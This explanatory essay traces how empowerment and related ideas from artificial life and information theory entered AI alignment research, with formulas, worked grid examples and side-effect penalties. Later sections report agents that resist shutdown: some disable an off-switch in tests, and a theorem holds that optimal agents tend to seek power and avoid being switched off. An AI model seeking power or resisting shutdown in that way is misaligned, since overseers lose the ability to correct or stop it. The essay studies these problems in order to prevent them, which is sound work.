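# How artificial life and sensorimotor information theory ideas entered AI alignment

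## What were artificial life and sensorimotor information theory about?

Artificial life is the study of living processes by building them in software, robots or chemistry. Sensorimotor information theory, a smaller body of work mostly from the 2000s onward, uses the mathematics of communication to measure how an agent's actions affect what it senses. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, from a bacterium to a robot. Both fields draw heavily on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, which began in the 1940s. Making AI safe was not a goal of any of these fields, but researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, have taken up several of their ideas. The main ones are empowerment (how much an agent can affect its world in ways it can sense), predictive information (how much an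 agent's past sensing helps predict its future sensing) and homeostasis (keeping vital quantities, such as temperature or energy, within a range that permits survival).

### Cybernetics and artificial life

Cybernetics grew out of a failed weapons project. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use an enemy plane's track to forecast where the plane would be when a shell arrived. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system detects the difference between the current state and the intended one and acts to reduce it, as a household thermostat does.

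Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, turned the idea into a general account of purpose. They counted a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful because signals from the target keep correcting its course. They did not count a clock, even though its maker had a purpose, because its hands are not moving toward a final position. They saw the same kind of correction in the body. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, which they took to control feedback in voluntary movement, shows no obvious trouble at rest. But when the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings in ever wider arcs until the water spills, much as a machine does when it overcorrects. They concluded that the same kind of behavioural analysis would work for machines and organisms.

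Negative feedback explains how a system reaches a goal, but not where the goal comes from. In the torpedo's case, an engineer supplied it. Some cyberneticians later built machines whose behaviour depended less on a detailed plan. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* (Sarosiek, 2024) describes two of them. Grey Walter's "tortoises" were small robots of the 1940s that sought out light and steered around obstacles using only basic sensors. W. Ross Ashby's homeostat adjusted its own parameters to regain stability after a disturbance. As Pickering notes, cyberneticians pictured the brain as engaged with the world through feedback loops, but in the 1950s computer science gave rise to symbolic AI, which models the brain as an organ of thought.

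Artificial life got its name from a workshop that Christopher Langton organised in Los Alamos in 1987. According to Inman Harvey's reference entry *Artificial Life*, the workshop brought together physicists, computer scientists, complexity theorists and biologists who wanted to find the abstract principles behind living things. Langton argued in his own *Artificial Life* that finding these principles would require people to make new forms of life. Biologists have only one example to study, carbon-based life on Earth, so they cannot easily separate what is essential to life from what is an accident of its history here. More examples would help, but life from elsewhere is unlikely to become available for study.

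The model for this approach was the mathematician John von Neumann's work on self-reproduction. Von Neumann imagined a machine floating on a pond among spare parts, able to build any machine from a description. Given a description of itself, it builds a copy, but the copy lacks a description and so cannot reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added a device that duplicates the description and attaches the duplicate to the copy. The machine thus uses the description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

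Langton also distinguished artificial life from AI. AI researchers wanted solutions, whereas artificial life researchers studied the ongoing activity itself, whatever state it ended in. A researcher watching a simulated creature forage, for example, has no correct answer to compare its behavior with. This difference in aims has held up better than Langton's criticism that AI had given up on neural networks, which now dominate the field. Motives within artificial life varied. Harvey mentions biologists looking for new theoretical tools, computer scientists hoping to create real life inside a computer, and engineers who wanted machines as robust as organisms. The engineers had some success, as the Sojourner rover, which NASA sent to Mars, drew on ideas from Rodney Brooks's robotics group at MIT.

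### The perception–action loop

To describe behaviour exactly without specifying a task, researchers used the perception–action loop, the cycle in which an agent's actions change the world and so change what it senses next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, write the loop with three variables: S for the sensor, A for the actuator (such as a muscle or motor) and R for the rest of the system. At time t, the state of the rest of the system, R(t), produces a sensor reading S(t), and the agent chooses an action A(t) based on that reading. That action and R(t) together produce the next state, R(t+1), which produces the next reading, S(t+1).

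The variable R includes the agent's own body as well as the outside world. If a robot's motor receives a command and the joint sticks, the command belongs to A and the sticking joint to R. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) draws the boundary in the same place and counts the noise in a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment. It also gives the agent a memory, so that an action can depend on earlier sensor readings as well as the latest one. With the body assigned to the environment, the agent is only a controller. Its information about the world is all based on the signals that pass around this loop, a point that *A Theory of Cheap Control in Embodied Systems* (2014) makes about the brain.

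Klyubin and colleagues accept an odd consequence of this. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but if you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, then from your own point of view you have no control over that neuron. An agent's actions are defined entirely by the effects it can sense. The outlook goes back to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who in 1909 described each animal as living in its own *Umwelt*, the world as its particular senses and actions present it.

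### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The mathematics came from telephone engineering. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated any link between a sender and a receiver as a channel and asked how much information could pass through it. Information is measured in bits, and a device with two stable positions can store one bit. A wall switch and a lamp can illustrate the three quantities that matter here. X is the position of the switch, and Y is the state of the lamp as seen by someone who cannot see the switch.

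Entropy measures how uncertain the observer is about X before looking at the lamp:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the switch is equally likely to be up or down, the entropy is 1 bit. If it is up nine times in ten, the observer can usually guess correctly, and the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If it is always up, the entropy is 0.

Mutual information is how many bits one variable tells about another, on average. It equals the uncertainty about X before seeing Y, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

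I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

With a reliable switch, up or down with equal chance, nothing remains uncertain once the observer sees the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Now suppose the wiring is faulty and one time in ten the lamp shows the opposite of what it should. It is tempting to subtract the errors and call the result 0.9 bits. Shannon explained why this is wrong: the observer does not know which signals are the false ones, so every signal becomes a little doubtful. The doubt that remains is

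0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

which leaves about 0.53, the figure that Roos (2014), in *Information-Theoretic Modeling*, gives for this channel. If someone disconnects the switch and the lamp goes on and off at random, it will still match the switch half the time by luck, but it carries 0 bits.

| Behaviour of the lamp | Wrong signals | Most bits per signal |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the switch | 0% | 1 |
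| Occasionally wrong | 1% | 0.92 |
| Often wrong | 10% | 0.53 |
| Disconnected, flickering at random | 50% | 0 |
| Wired backwards | 100% | 1 |

These numbers assume that a false signal looks exactly like a true one, as in the channel that MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses to model a noisy disk drive. If the lamp glowed red whenever the wiring failed, the observer would know which signals to ignore, and the figure really would be 0.9. The lamp in the last row always does the opposite of what the switch is set to, but it still carries a full bit because an observer can always work out the switch's position from it. Shannon had set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", and the measure reflects whether outcomes differ but not whether anyone wants them.

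Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a channel allows, over all ways of choosing its input:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all distributions p(x)

Capacity differs from mutual information when, for example, someone leaves a working switch up nine times in ten. The mutual information between the switch and the lamp is then only about 0.47 bits, but the capacity is still 1 bit, because the person could use both positions equally often. Capacity therefore measures what a sender could do, regardless of what they actually do. Klyubin and colleagues also point out that mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show whether the switch controls the lamp or the lamp controls the switch. Capacity has a direction because it assumes that someone is free to set the input.

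Information theory extends easily from telephones to organisms. An agent's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from its possible actions to what it will later sense. Predictive information is the mutual information between a signal's past and its future.

### Behaviour without a task

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a more general way to guide adaptive systems than utility functions or homeostasis. Engineers usually steer such a system with a utility function, a rule that scores how good each situation is, but they have to design and adjust a new one for every system and task. Living things seem to manage without this, even though evolution cannot prepare an animal for every situation and selection through death works poorly in a small population. Homeostasis is part of how they manage, but each species needs its own set of quantities to regulate.

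A drive can help an animal survive without the animal having any idea of survival. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the example of a burnt animal, which moves away from the fire because it feels pain, not because it has weighed the fire's effect on its health and risk of death. On the whole, this response keeps it alive. But a well-fed animal in no pain still explores and plays. The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci used the term intrinsic motivation for doing something "for its inherent satisfaction". In robotics and artificial life, the term has the more technical meaning of a drive computed from the agent's own experience rather than from an assigned task.

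By 2013 there were several candidates for an agent's intrinsic motivation. Jürgen Schmidhuber's artificial curiosity rewards an agent for avoiding both what it can fully predict and what is random. Luc Steels's autotelic principle keeps an agent where learning is challenging but not overwhelming. Under homeokinesis, a dynamic relative of homeostasis, an agent acts so that its own adaptive model can predict what happens next. Salge and colleagues point out that such an agent tends to settle into stable, easily predicted surroundings, so designers have to add something to keep its behaviour rich.

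Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, list four properties that these drives usually share. First, they are task-independent, so the agent has a reason to act even when there is nothing it needs to do. Second, the agent can compute them from its own perspective, using its own sensor input. Empowerment requires only a short-range model of what the agent will sense after each action, not a model of the whole world. Salge and Polani mostly assume that the agent already has an accurate short-range model, though acquiring one can be hard. Third, the same measure applies to many different bodies with little or no retuning, so an engineer who swaps a robot's wheels for legs need not write a new objective.

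The fourth property is sensitivity to embodiment, meaning that the same formula produces different behaviour depending on the agent's body, sensors and surroundings. Salge and Polani cite simulations in which an agent driven only by empowerment, and able to move and place blocks, rebuilt its world into structures that reflected its embodiment, although nobody had specified what it should build.

### The question that alignment researchers ask

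Most work on AI agents starts with a task that someone has chosen. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The reward normally represents the chosen task. Intrinsic motivation is compatible with reinforcement learning, since a score computed from the agent's own experience can serve as a reward. But Salge and Polani stress that intrinsic motivation has a different purpose, which is to give an agent an incentive to act when there is no task to learn.

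Alignment researchers worry about the gap between the reward or instruction an AI system receives and what people meant by it. A cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera detects no dirt could earn that reward by covering the camera. The worry is made more serious by instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, a system for designing drugs and a system for trading shares would both get further with more computing power, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off.

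Researchers in artificial life asked what an agent does when nobody tells it what to do, while alignment researchers ask how to make an agent do what people want. They can therefore judge the same behaviour differently. Salge and Polani observe that an agent maximising its empowerment tends to preserve itself, and they count this in the measure's favour because a broken robot is useless. Someone worried about instrumental convergence would see the same tendency as an early warning, because nobody told the agent to protect itself.

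## What is empowerment, and what was it invented to do?

Empowerment measures how much an agent could affect what it will later sense. Klyubin and colleagues proposed it to explain how an animal with no task, and no way of calculating its chances of survival, could tell a good situation from a bad one.

### From homeostasis to options

Homeostasis is only part of the answer, because it has to regulate different variables in each species. Klyubin and colleagues looked for a single quantity that could guide any organism. It had to be local, so that an animal could estimate it from limited experience, without a map of the whole world. They also expected it to speed up evolution by giving individuals useful feedback during their lifetimes.

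They began with things that matter to particular creatures, such as sugar to a bacterium, social status to a chimpanzee, and money to a person. In each case, having more gives the creature more options. A well-fed bacterium lives longer and can reach more places, and a high-ranking chimpanzee has a wider choice of mates. Players of the board game Othello follow a similar rule of thumb that, other things being equal, the player with more legal moves is better off.

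Counting moves is not enough, because different moves can have the same result. Turning a page with your left hand or your right counts as one option if you notice only which page is open, but as two if you also feel which hand is moving. Klyubin and colleagues drew on the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals see a place in terms of what they can perceive and do there. They therefore treated two outcomes as different only if the agent could tell them apart with its own sensors.

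Gibson had rejected Shannon's measure of information for this purpose, arguing that "the world does not speak to the observer". Klyubin and colleagues replied that Ashby, the builder of the homeostat, had already applied information theory to control without assuming that anyone was sending a message.

### The definition

An agent's n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading that follows them:

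E = max I(A(t), …, A(t+n−1); S(t+n)), taken over all distributions of action sequences

The agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and reads its sensor only at the end. The result usually depends on where the agent is, so each situation has its own empowerment value.

Because empowerment is a capacity, it does not depend on the agent's habits. Two people in the same unlocked room have the same empowerment even if one never goes out, and locking the door lowers it for both. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as preparedness, pointing out that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

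### A worked example

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, also from 2005, places an agent on a large square grid. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move to one of the four neighbouring cells, and its sensor reports its position. Nothing is random, so each sequence of actions leads to exactly one reading. In this case, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

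With one step the agent can reach five cells, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. With two steps it has 25 possible sequences but can reach only 13 cells, because some sequences end in the same cell, such as north then east and east then north. From a corner, it can reach only six cells within two steps.

| Situation | Action sequences | Different final readings | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
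| Open grid, 1 step | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Open grid, 2 steps | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner, 2 steps | 25 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Open grid, 5 steps | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| Dead agent, 2 steps | 25 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows Klyubin and colleagues' suggestion for handling predators. Once a predator has eaten the agent, the agent's actions no longer have any effect. They all lead to the same outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. This is why an agent that maximises its empowerment tends to preserve itself.

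Even in this example, using capacity instead of plain mutual information changes the result. If the agent chose each of the 25 two-step sequences equally often, it would end up back where it started five times in 25, but two cells to the north only once. The mutual information would then be 3.54 bits. To reach the capacity of 3.70 bits, the agent must choose its sequences so that it ends up in each of the 13 cells equally often.

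Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. If the agent cannot move the box, it gets in the agent's way, and nearby 5-step empowerment drops slightly, from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. If the agent can push the box, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. But this gain depends on the agent sensing the box. If the agent senses only its own position, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though it can still push the box.

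### Noise, calculation and choice

Noise lowers empowerment because it makes the results of different actions overlap. Suppose the grid is slippery, and one time in five the agent lands at random on one of the five cells within reach, whatever action it chose. Its 1-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to about 1.37, equivalent to roughly 2.6 perfectly reliable options.

Counting cells no longer works in a noisy world, so researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method from 1972 for finding the capacity of a channel. It requires the probability of each sensor reading, s, after each action sequence, a. The calculation starts by giving all sequences the same probability. It then works out how distinctive the results of each sequence are, compared with the average results of the current mix:

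d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

The calculation then multiplies the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a) and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It repeats these steps until the average of d(a), which is the estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example of what this achieves. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses among them with equal probability, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, as though it had almost no control. Because the last action has a distinctive result, a single round of the algorithm raises its probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2. The estimate then becomes 1 bit, the correct value for a choice between two outcomes.

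To act on empowerment, an agent predicts the state that would follow each available action and calculates that state's empowerment. It then takes the action with the highest value, or the highest average value if the result is uncertain. The algorithm finds a mix of action sequences only to calculate empowerment, and the agent does not choose its actions from that mix.

In a maze, an agent following this rule moves towards cells from which it can reach many others in a set number of steps, and stops when no neighbouring cell has higher empowerment. Such cells tend to be central. Klyubin and colleagues found that, in a maze of 100 cells, those with high 10-step empowerment usually had the shortest average distance to all the others.

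### Evolving sensors and movements

An animal can also gain empowerment by having a better body, and Klyubin and colleagues tested this with simulated evolution. In their first experiment, an agent with the same five moves lived on an infinite grid, with a source at the centre whose signal weakened with distance. Its sensor was a set of sampling points around its body, and the reading was the point with the strongest signal. Evolution could add or remove points, with a maximum of 20, and favoured sensors that gave high 4-step empowerment, with a tiny penalty for each point. They repeated this for six starting positions, with at least ten runs of 1,000 generations.

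Near the source, the best sensors were clusters of points around the source's location, so a reading showed the agent's approximate position relative to it. At the source and ten cells to one side, these sensors reached 4.32 bits, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. Twenty or more cells away, evolution produced sensors that registered only the direction of the source, and empowerment was between 2.81 and 3.25 bits. The empowerment measure alone caused this switch from position to direction, since nothing in the set-up distinguished the two.

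In the second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues fixed the sensor and let the movements evolve. The sensor had 16 possible readings for the rough direction of the source. The agent could have up to ten different moves, each covering at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. Close to the source, four different moves were enough to reach 4 bits, the sensor's limit. Farther out, the agent could not reach the other side of the source in four steps, so its empowerment was only 2.81 bits. Evolution cut its moves to two or three, because more would not have increased its empowerment. With longer jumps, it reached 4 bits from all six positions.

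These experiments show that selecting for empowerment can fit a body to its surroundings, but not that nature selects for it. Eight years later, Salge and colleagues still listed it as a hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, and said the evidence was not conclusive.

### Balancing a pendulum and a bicycle

Real bodies move smoothly, not from cell to cell, so Jung and colleagues extended the empowerment calculation to continuous states, using random samples to estimate the probabilities. They tested the method on simulated problems that engineers use to compare control methods.

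One was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. The agent could apply five levels of force and looked three steps ahead, so it compared 125 action sequences. Starting with the pendulum hanging down, the agent swung it back and forth to build speed, brought it upright and kept it there. Jung and colleagues also calculated the best solution for an agent with the explicit goal of getting the pendulum upright as fast as possible, and the two agents behaved almost identically.

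The second problem was a bicycle moving at constant speed, whose rider could shift their weight or turn the handlebars. The agent was not instructed to stay upright, but it did so for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and tipping speeds. In many of the cases where the bicycle fell, recovery was impossible.

In both cases the agent already knew the physics, but in a further test it had to learn how the pendulum moved while using empowerment to choose its actions. It settled into steady behaviour after three attempts. A standard learning method called RMAX, which pursued the explicit goal, needed between 23 and 165 attempts, although it eventually scored somewhat better on that goal. The comparison gave empowerment an advantage, because RMAX had to learn the goal as well as the physics and generalised more coarsely from experience.

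Jung and colleagues suggest that empowerment succeeded on these tasks because they are all about survival. In the simulation, a bicycle that falls can never act again, so it has zero empowerment, and an agent that seeks options will stay upright. The results show that empowerment can replace a hand-written goal when the goal is to survive, but they provide little evidence about other tasks.

### From exact capacity to deep learning

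The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has to go through every action sequence and every possible outcome. With five actions, there are 3,125 five-step sequences and almost ten million ten-step sequences. The number of outcomes can be even larger if the agent sees through a camera, since even a grid of 20 by 20 black or white pixels can form 2⁴⁰⁰ different images.

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round this at Google DeepMind. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can ask how well the actions predict the outcome, or how well someone who sees the outcome could guess the actions. Mohamed and Rezende chose the second question and trained a neural network to do the guessing. If it guesses well, the actions must have had distinguishable effects, so its performance sets a lower bound on the mutual information:

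I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + average of log q(a | s′, s)

Here s is the starting state, s′ is the final state, a is the action sequence, and q is the probability that the network assigns to the sequence the agent took. The bound gets closer to the true value as the network's predictions improve.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the guessing network learns from records of what the agent did and where it ended up. In the second, other networks learn which action sequences are easiest to tell apart by their results, and from that, how much empowerment each state has. Once trained, these networks can estimate a new state's empowerment in one quick pass, without listing all the possibilities. Another network extracts the states from images, so the agent can work directly from pixels.

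To check the method, Mohamed and Rezende compared it with the exact calculation in simple rooms with no more than 400 states. The two agreed closely and peaked in the same places, such as the centre of a large room. They then tried worlds too complex for the exact method, giving the agents no outside reward. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall to keep the lava out. In a pair of rooms separated by a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. An agent with a predator behind it learned to escape.

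An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, summed up the experiments as "we tried it on some toy problems and it seemed to work ok" and doubted that the paper would have a major impact. The complaint about toy problems was fair, but the prediction was less accurate. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) describes several later methods that use similar lower bounds to teach agents a range of distinct skills without any reward.

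### The original assumptions and the objections to them

Klyubin and colleagues assumed that an agent's own sensors determine which effects of its actions count toward its empowerment. In their example, selection for empowerment would remove the eyes of an animal living in total darkness. But if the animal could produce a flash and see it, selection would keep both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash was useless. This assumption weakened as the idea spread. Jung and colleagues, and then Mohamed and Rezende, measured the effect of actions on the next state instead of on a sensor reading. In the DeepMind experiments, the agent saw an image of its surroundings, so everything in view counted. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, put the sensor back into the formula as a separate term that selects which parts of the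 future the agent tries to control.

A second assumption was that **the horizon is short**. An agent that looks five steps ahead cannot see a cliff, or a useful tool, that is six steps away. But a long horizon can make empowerment the same everywhere. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent with enough steps can reach every cell from anywhere, so its empowerment is always log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and gives it no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful, all-knowing agent has no reason to prefer one situation to another. Schneider and colleagues found the same flatness in a small grid world at 32 steps. They add up the empowerment for every horizon, giving less weight to longer ones, so the designer doesn't have to pick a single horizon.

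Longer horizons also take more computation. Salge and colleagues describe one way to reduce it, which is to keep only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment and build longer ones from where those end. Shah and colleagues treat actions as small changes with Gaussian noise, so that a quick formula replaces the search. This works less well when a small action can open up new possibilities, as when an agent reaches a box it can push. Mohamed and Rezende's learned bound is a third approach, but Schneider and colleagues still list efficient estimation at large scale as future work.

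The third assumption was that **the body matters**. In Salge and colleagues' pendulum example, an agent with a weak motor swings the pendulum upright, but one with a strong enough motor may leave it hanging, because the agent can reach all the positions it needs from there. The same formula can therefore produce opposite behaviour in two machines that differ only in strength. The designer's choices also affect the result. Jung and colleagues had to set the horizon and the amount of noise for each problem by trial and error. With too little noise, all actions look different and every state scores close to the maximum, while too much noise makes all actions look alike.

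Finally, **no goal appears** in the formula. Maximising empowerment will not make a pendulum stop at an angle someone has chosen, or take an agent to a particular corner of a maze. Salge and colleagues wrote in 2013 that how to add such goals was "fully open". Jung and colleagues had already argued, however, that empowerment is a good way to prepare for a goal that has not yet been set, much as a goalkeeper facing a penalty waits midway between the posts. Schneider and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training agents to maximise empowerment and then giving them places to reach. These agents learned faster than agents that started from scratch when both used a simple learning algorithm, but there was no clear benefit with PPO, a more advanced one.

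The formula doesn't include anyone else's goals either. Salge and colleagues report that when two agents share a world and each maximises its own empowerment, in some situations one can gain only if the other loses. Shah and colleagues simulated two such agents as pendulums joined by a tendon, and found that they cooperated when they were about equally strong, but that when one was stronger it came to dominate the other.

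## Why did safety researchers come to see an AI's own empowerment as a danger?

An agent that maximises its empowerment keeps itself working and its options open. For the simulated bicycle rider this was harmless, because the main way to lose options was to fall over. A capable AI system would also lose options if someone restricted its access or switched it off, and it could gain more by acquiring money, computers or control over people.

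The worry about such behaviour arose separately from work on empowerment. As Tarsney (2025) recounts in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Later researchers grouped these means as forms of power, and turned to empowerment while working on the more modest problem of how to stop a robot from doing damage on the way to its goal.

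### Penalising influence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that has to move a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer could subtract reward for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects.

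One idea from Amodei and colleagues was to penalise a robot's influence, so that it would avoid positions from which it could easily do damage. For example, we might not want a cleaning robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. Empowerment was probably the best-known measure of influence. Researchers usually had agents maximise it, but Amodei and colleagues considered having them minimise it while they did their task.

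"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explained that penalizing empowerment would not quite work as a way to limit an AI's impact, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, not how much its actions matter. If an agent can either press a button that cuts the power to a million homes or leave it alone, the button gives it at most 1 bit of empowerment, as much as a light switch would. But if someone writes down everything the agent does, every sequence of actions leaves a different record, so the agent has the maximum possible empowerment even if it affects nothing else. On the open grid described earlier, such a record would raise 5-step empowerment from 5.93 bits to 11.61.

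"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, gives two examples in which empowerment is a poor measure of an agent's impact. In the first, someone writes down everything the agent does, which gives the agent maximum empowerment even if its impact is low. This happens because the paper defines empowerment over the future state of the environment, which includes the notes. In Klyubin and colleagues' version, the notes would count only if the agent could see them. In the second, the agent can press a button that cuts power to a million homes, which counts as at most one bit of empowerment under either definition, despite the large impact.

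Penalizing empowerment could also backfire, since an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues still found it encouraging that such a simple measure could capture a general notion of influence, and left better variants to future research.

### Penalising the loss of options

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) took almost the opposite approach, penalising an agent for destroying options rather than for having them. Their penalty compares the current state with a baseline, and both the choice of baseline and the method of comparison can cause problems.

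The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. In one of the small grid worlds used by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. Once the person eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. To avoid both problems, the researchers compared the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and projected both situations forward to catch delayed effects.

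For the comparison itself, they rejected a simple test of whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. An agent that has broken one vase already fails that test completely, so it has no reason to spare the next hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state the world could be in:

penalty = (1/N) Σ max(R(baseline → s) − R(now → s), 0)

Here N is the number of states, and R is how easily the agent can get from one state to another, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (immediate). The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. Pushing a box into a corner gets a larger penalty than pushing it along a wall, because the agent can then no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

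Krakovna and colleagues also considered penalising a drop in empowerment, but this would miss some damage because empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can bring about, not on which ones. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, and it would then receive no penalty for destroying the sushi. Relative reachability is measured for each state separately, so a new option cannot make up for a lost one.

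Attainable utility preservation extends the idea from states to goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave an agent its real task and a set of other reward functions, often generated at random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could do on each of these other goals if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

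Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect under the i-th reward function after taking that action in state s. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus a scaled version of this penalty. In one test, five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that very different goals depend on many of the same things, so protecting a few of those goals tends to protect the one the designer intended.

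The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalised for gains as well as losses. Penalising gains matters because an agent that is about to be shut down could improve its prospects on nearly every goal by disabling its off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues that used inaction as the baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. The drawback is that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

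The simplest version of attainable utility preservation failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead, and disabling the switch made little difference that soon. For the goal of staying on, the penalty was 1, but a full comparison with being shut down would have made it 250. To remedy this, Turner and colleagues had the agent predict several steps of inaction after each choice, so that the comparison included the shutdown.

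They set empowerment aside because it depends too much on how a designer encodes the agent's actions. Renaming or duplicating actions doesn't change a channel's capacity, but combining three small movements into one action does, because the agent can then get further in the same number of steps. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), instead objects that empowerment can jump when the designer changes the horizon.

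### A theorem about power

Penalising gains makes sense only if agents would otherwise tend to seek them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove that they would. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and wrote their measure of it in capitals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula averages over many possible reward functions R, each assigning a number to every state of the world. V\*(s) is the total reward an agent would collect from state s onwards if it acted perfectly under R. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less each step counts than the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control which state it is already in, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

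In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it enters a hallway with three rooms and must choose one to stay in. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. Once the agent is off, it has only one possible future, with an average reward of 1/2. From the hallway it can choose the best of three rooms, and the best of three random numbers averages 3/4, so the hallway has more POWER.

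Any four different rewards can be assigned to the off state and the three rooms, one to each, in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to the off state in 6 of these and to a room in the other 18. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore go right in 18 of the 24 cases.

The theorem generalises this counting argument. Suppose one choice leads to a larger set of final outcomes than another, and each outcome in the smaller set has a counterpart in the larger one. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Being switched off is a single outcome that the agent cannot leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding the ghosts is best under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result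 for agents that discount the future, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

The theorem isn't true by definition, because the move that leads to more POWER is sometimes less likely to be the best one. Suppose an agent can stay in any of three rooms, A, B and C. It can start by entering A or B, and can later move from A to B and from B to C. Room A has more POWER than B (3/4 against 2/3, when the agent gives the distant future nearly full weight), because the agent can reach all three rooms from A. But starting with A is best only if A has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the agent does better by going straight to B. Turner and colleagues give a case with the same figures.

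POWER and empowerment both grow with the number of outcomes within reach, but at different rates:

| Final outcomes to choose from | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (switched off) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.999 |

POWER levels off because the best of many random rewards is already close to 1. It stays above 0 for an agent that is switched off, because some reward functions reward being off.

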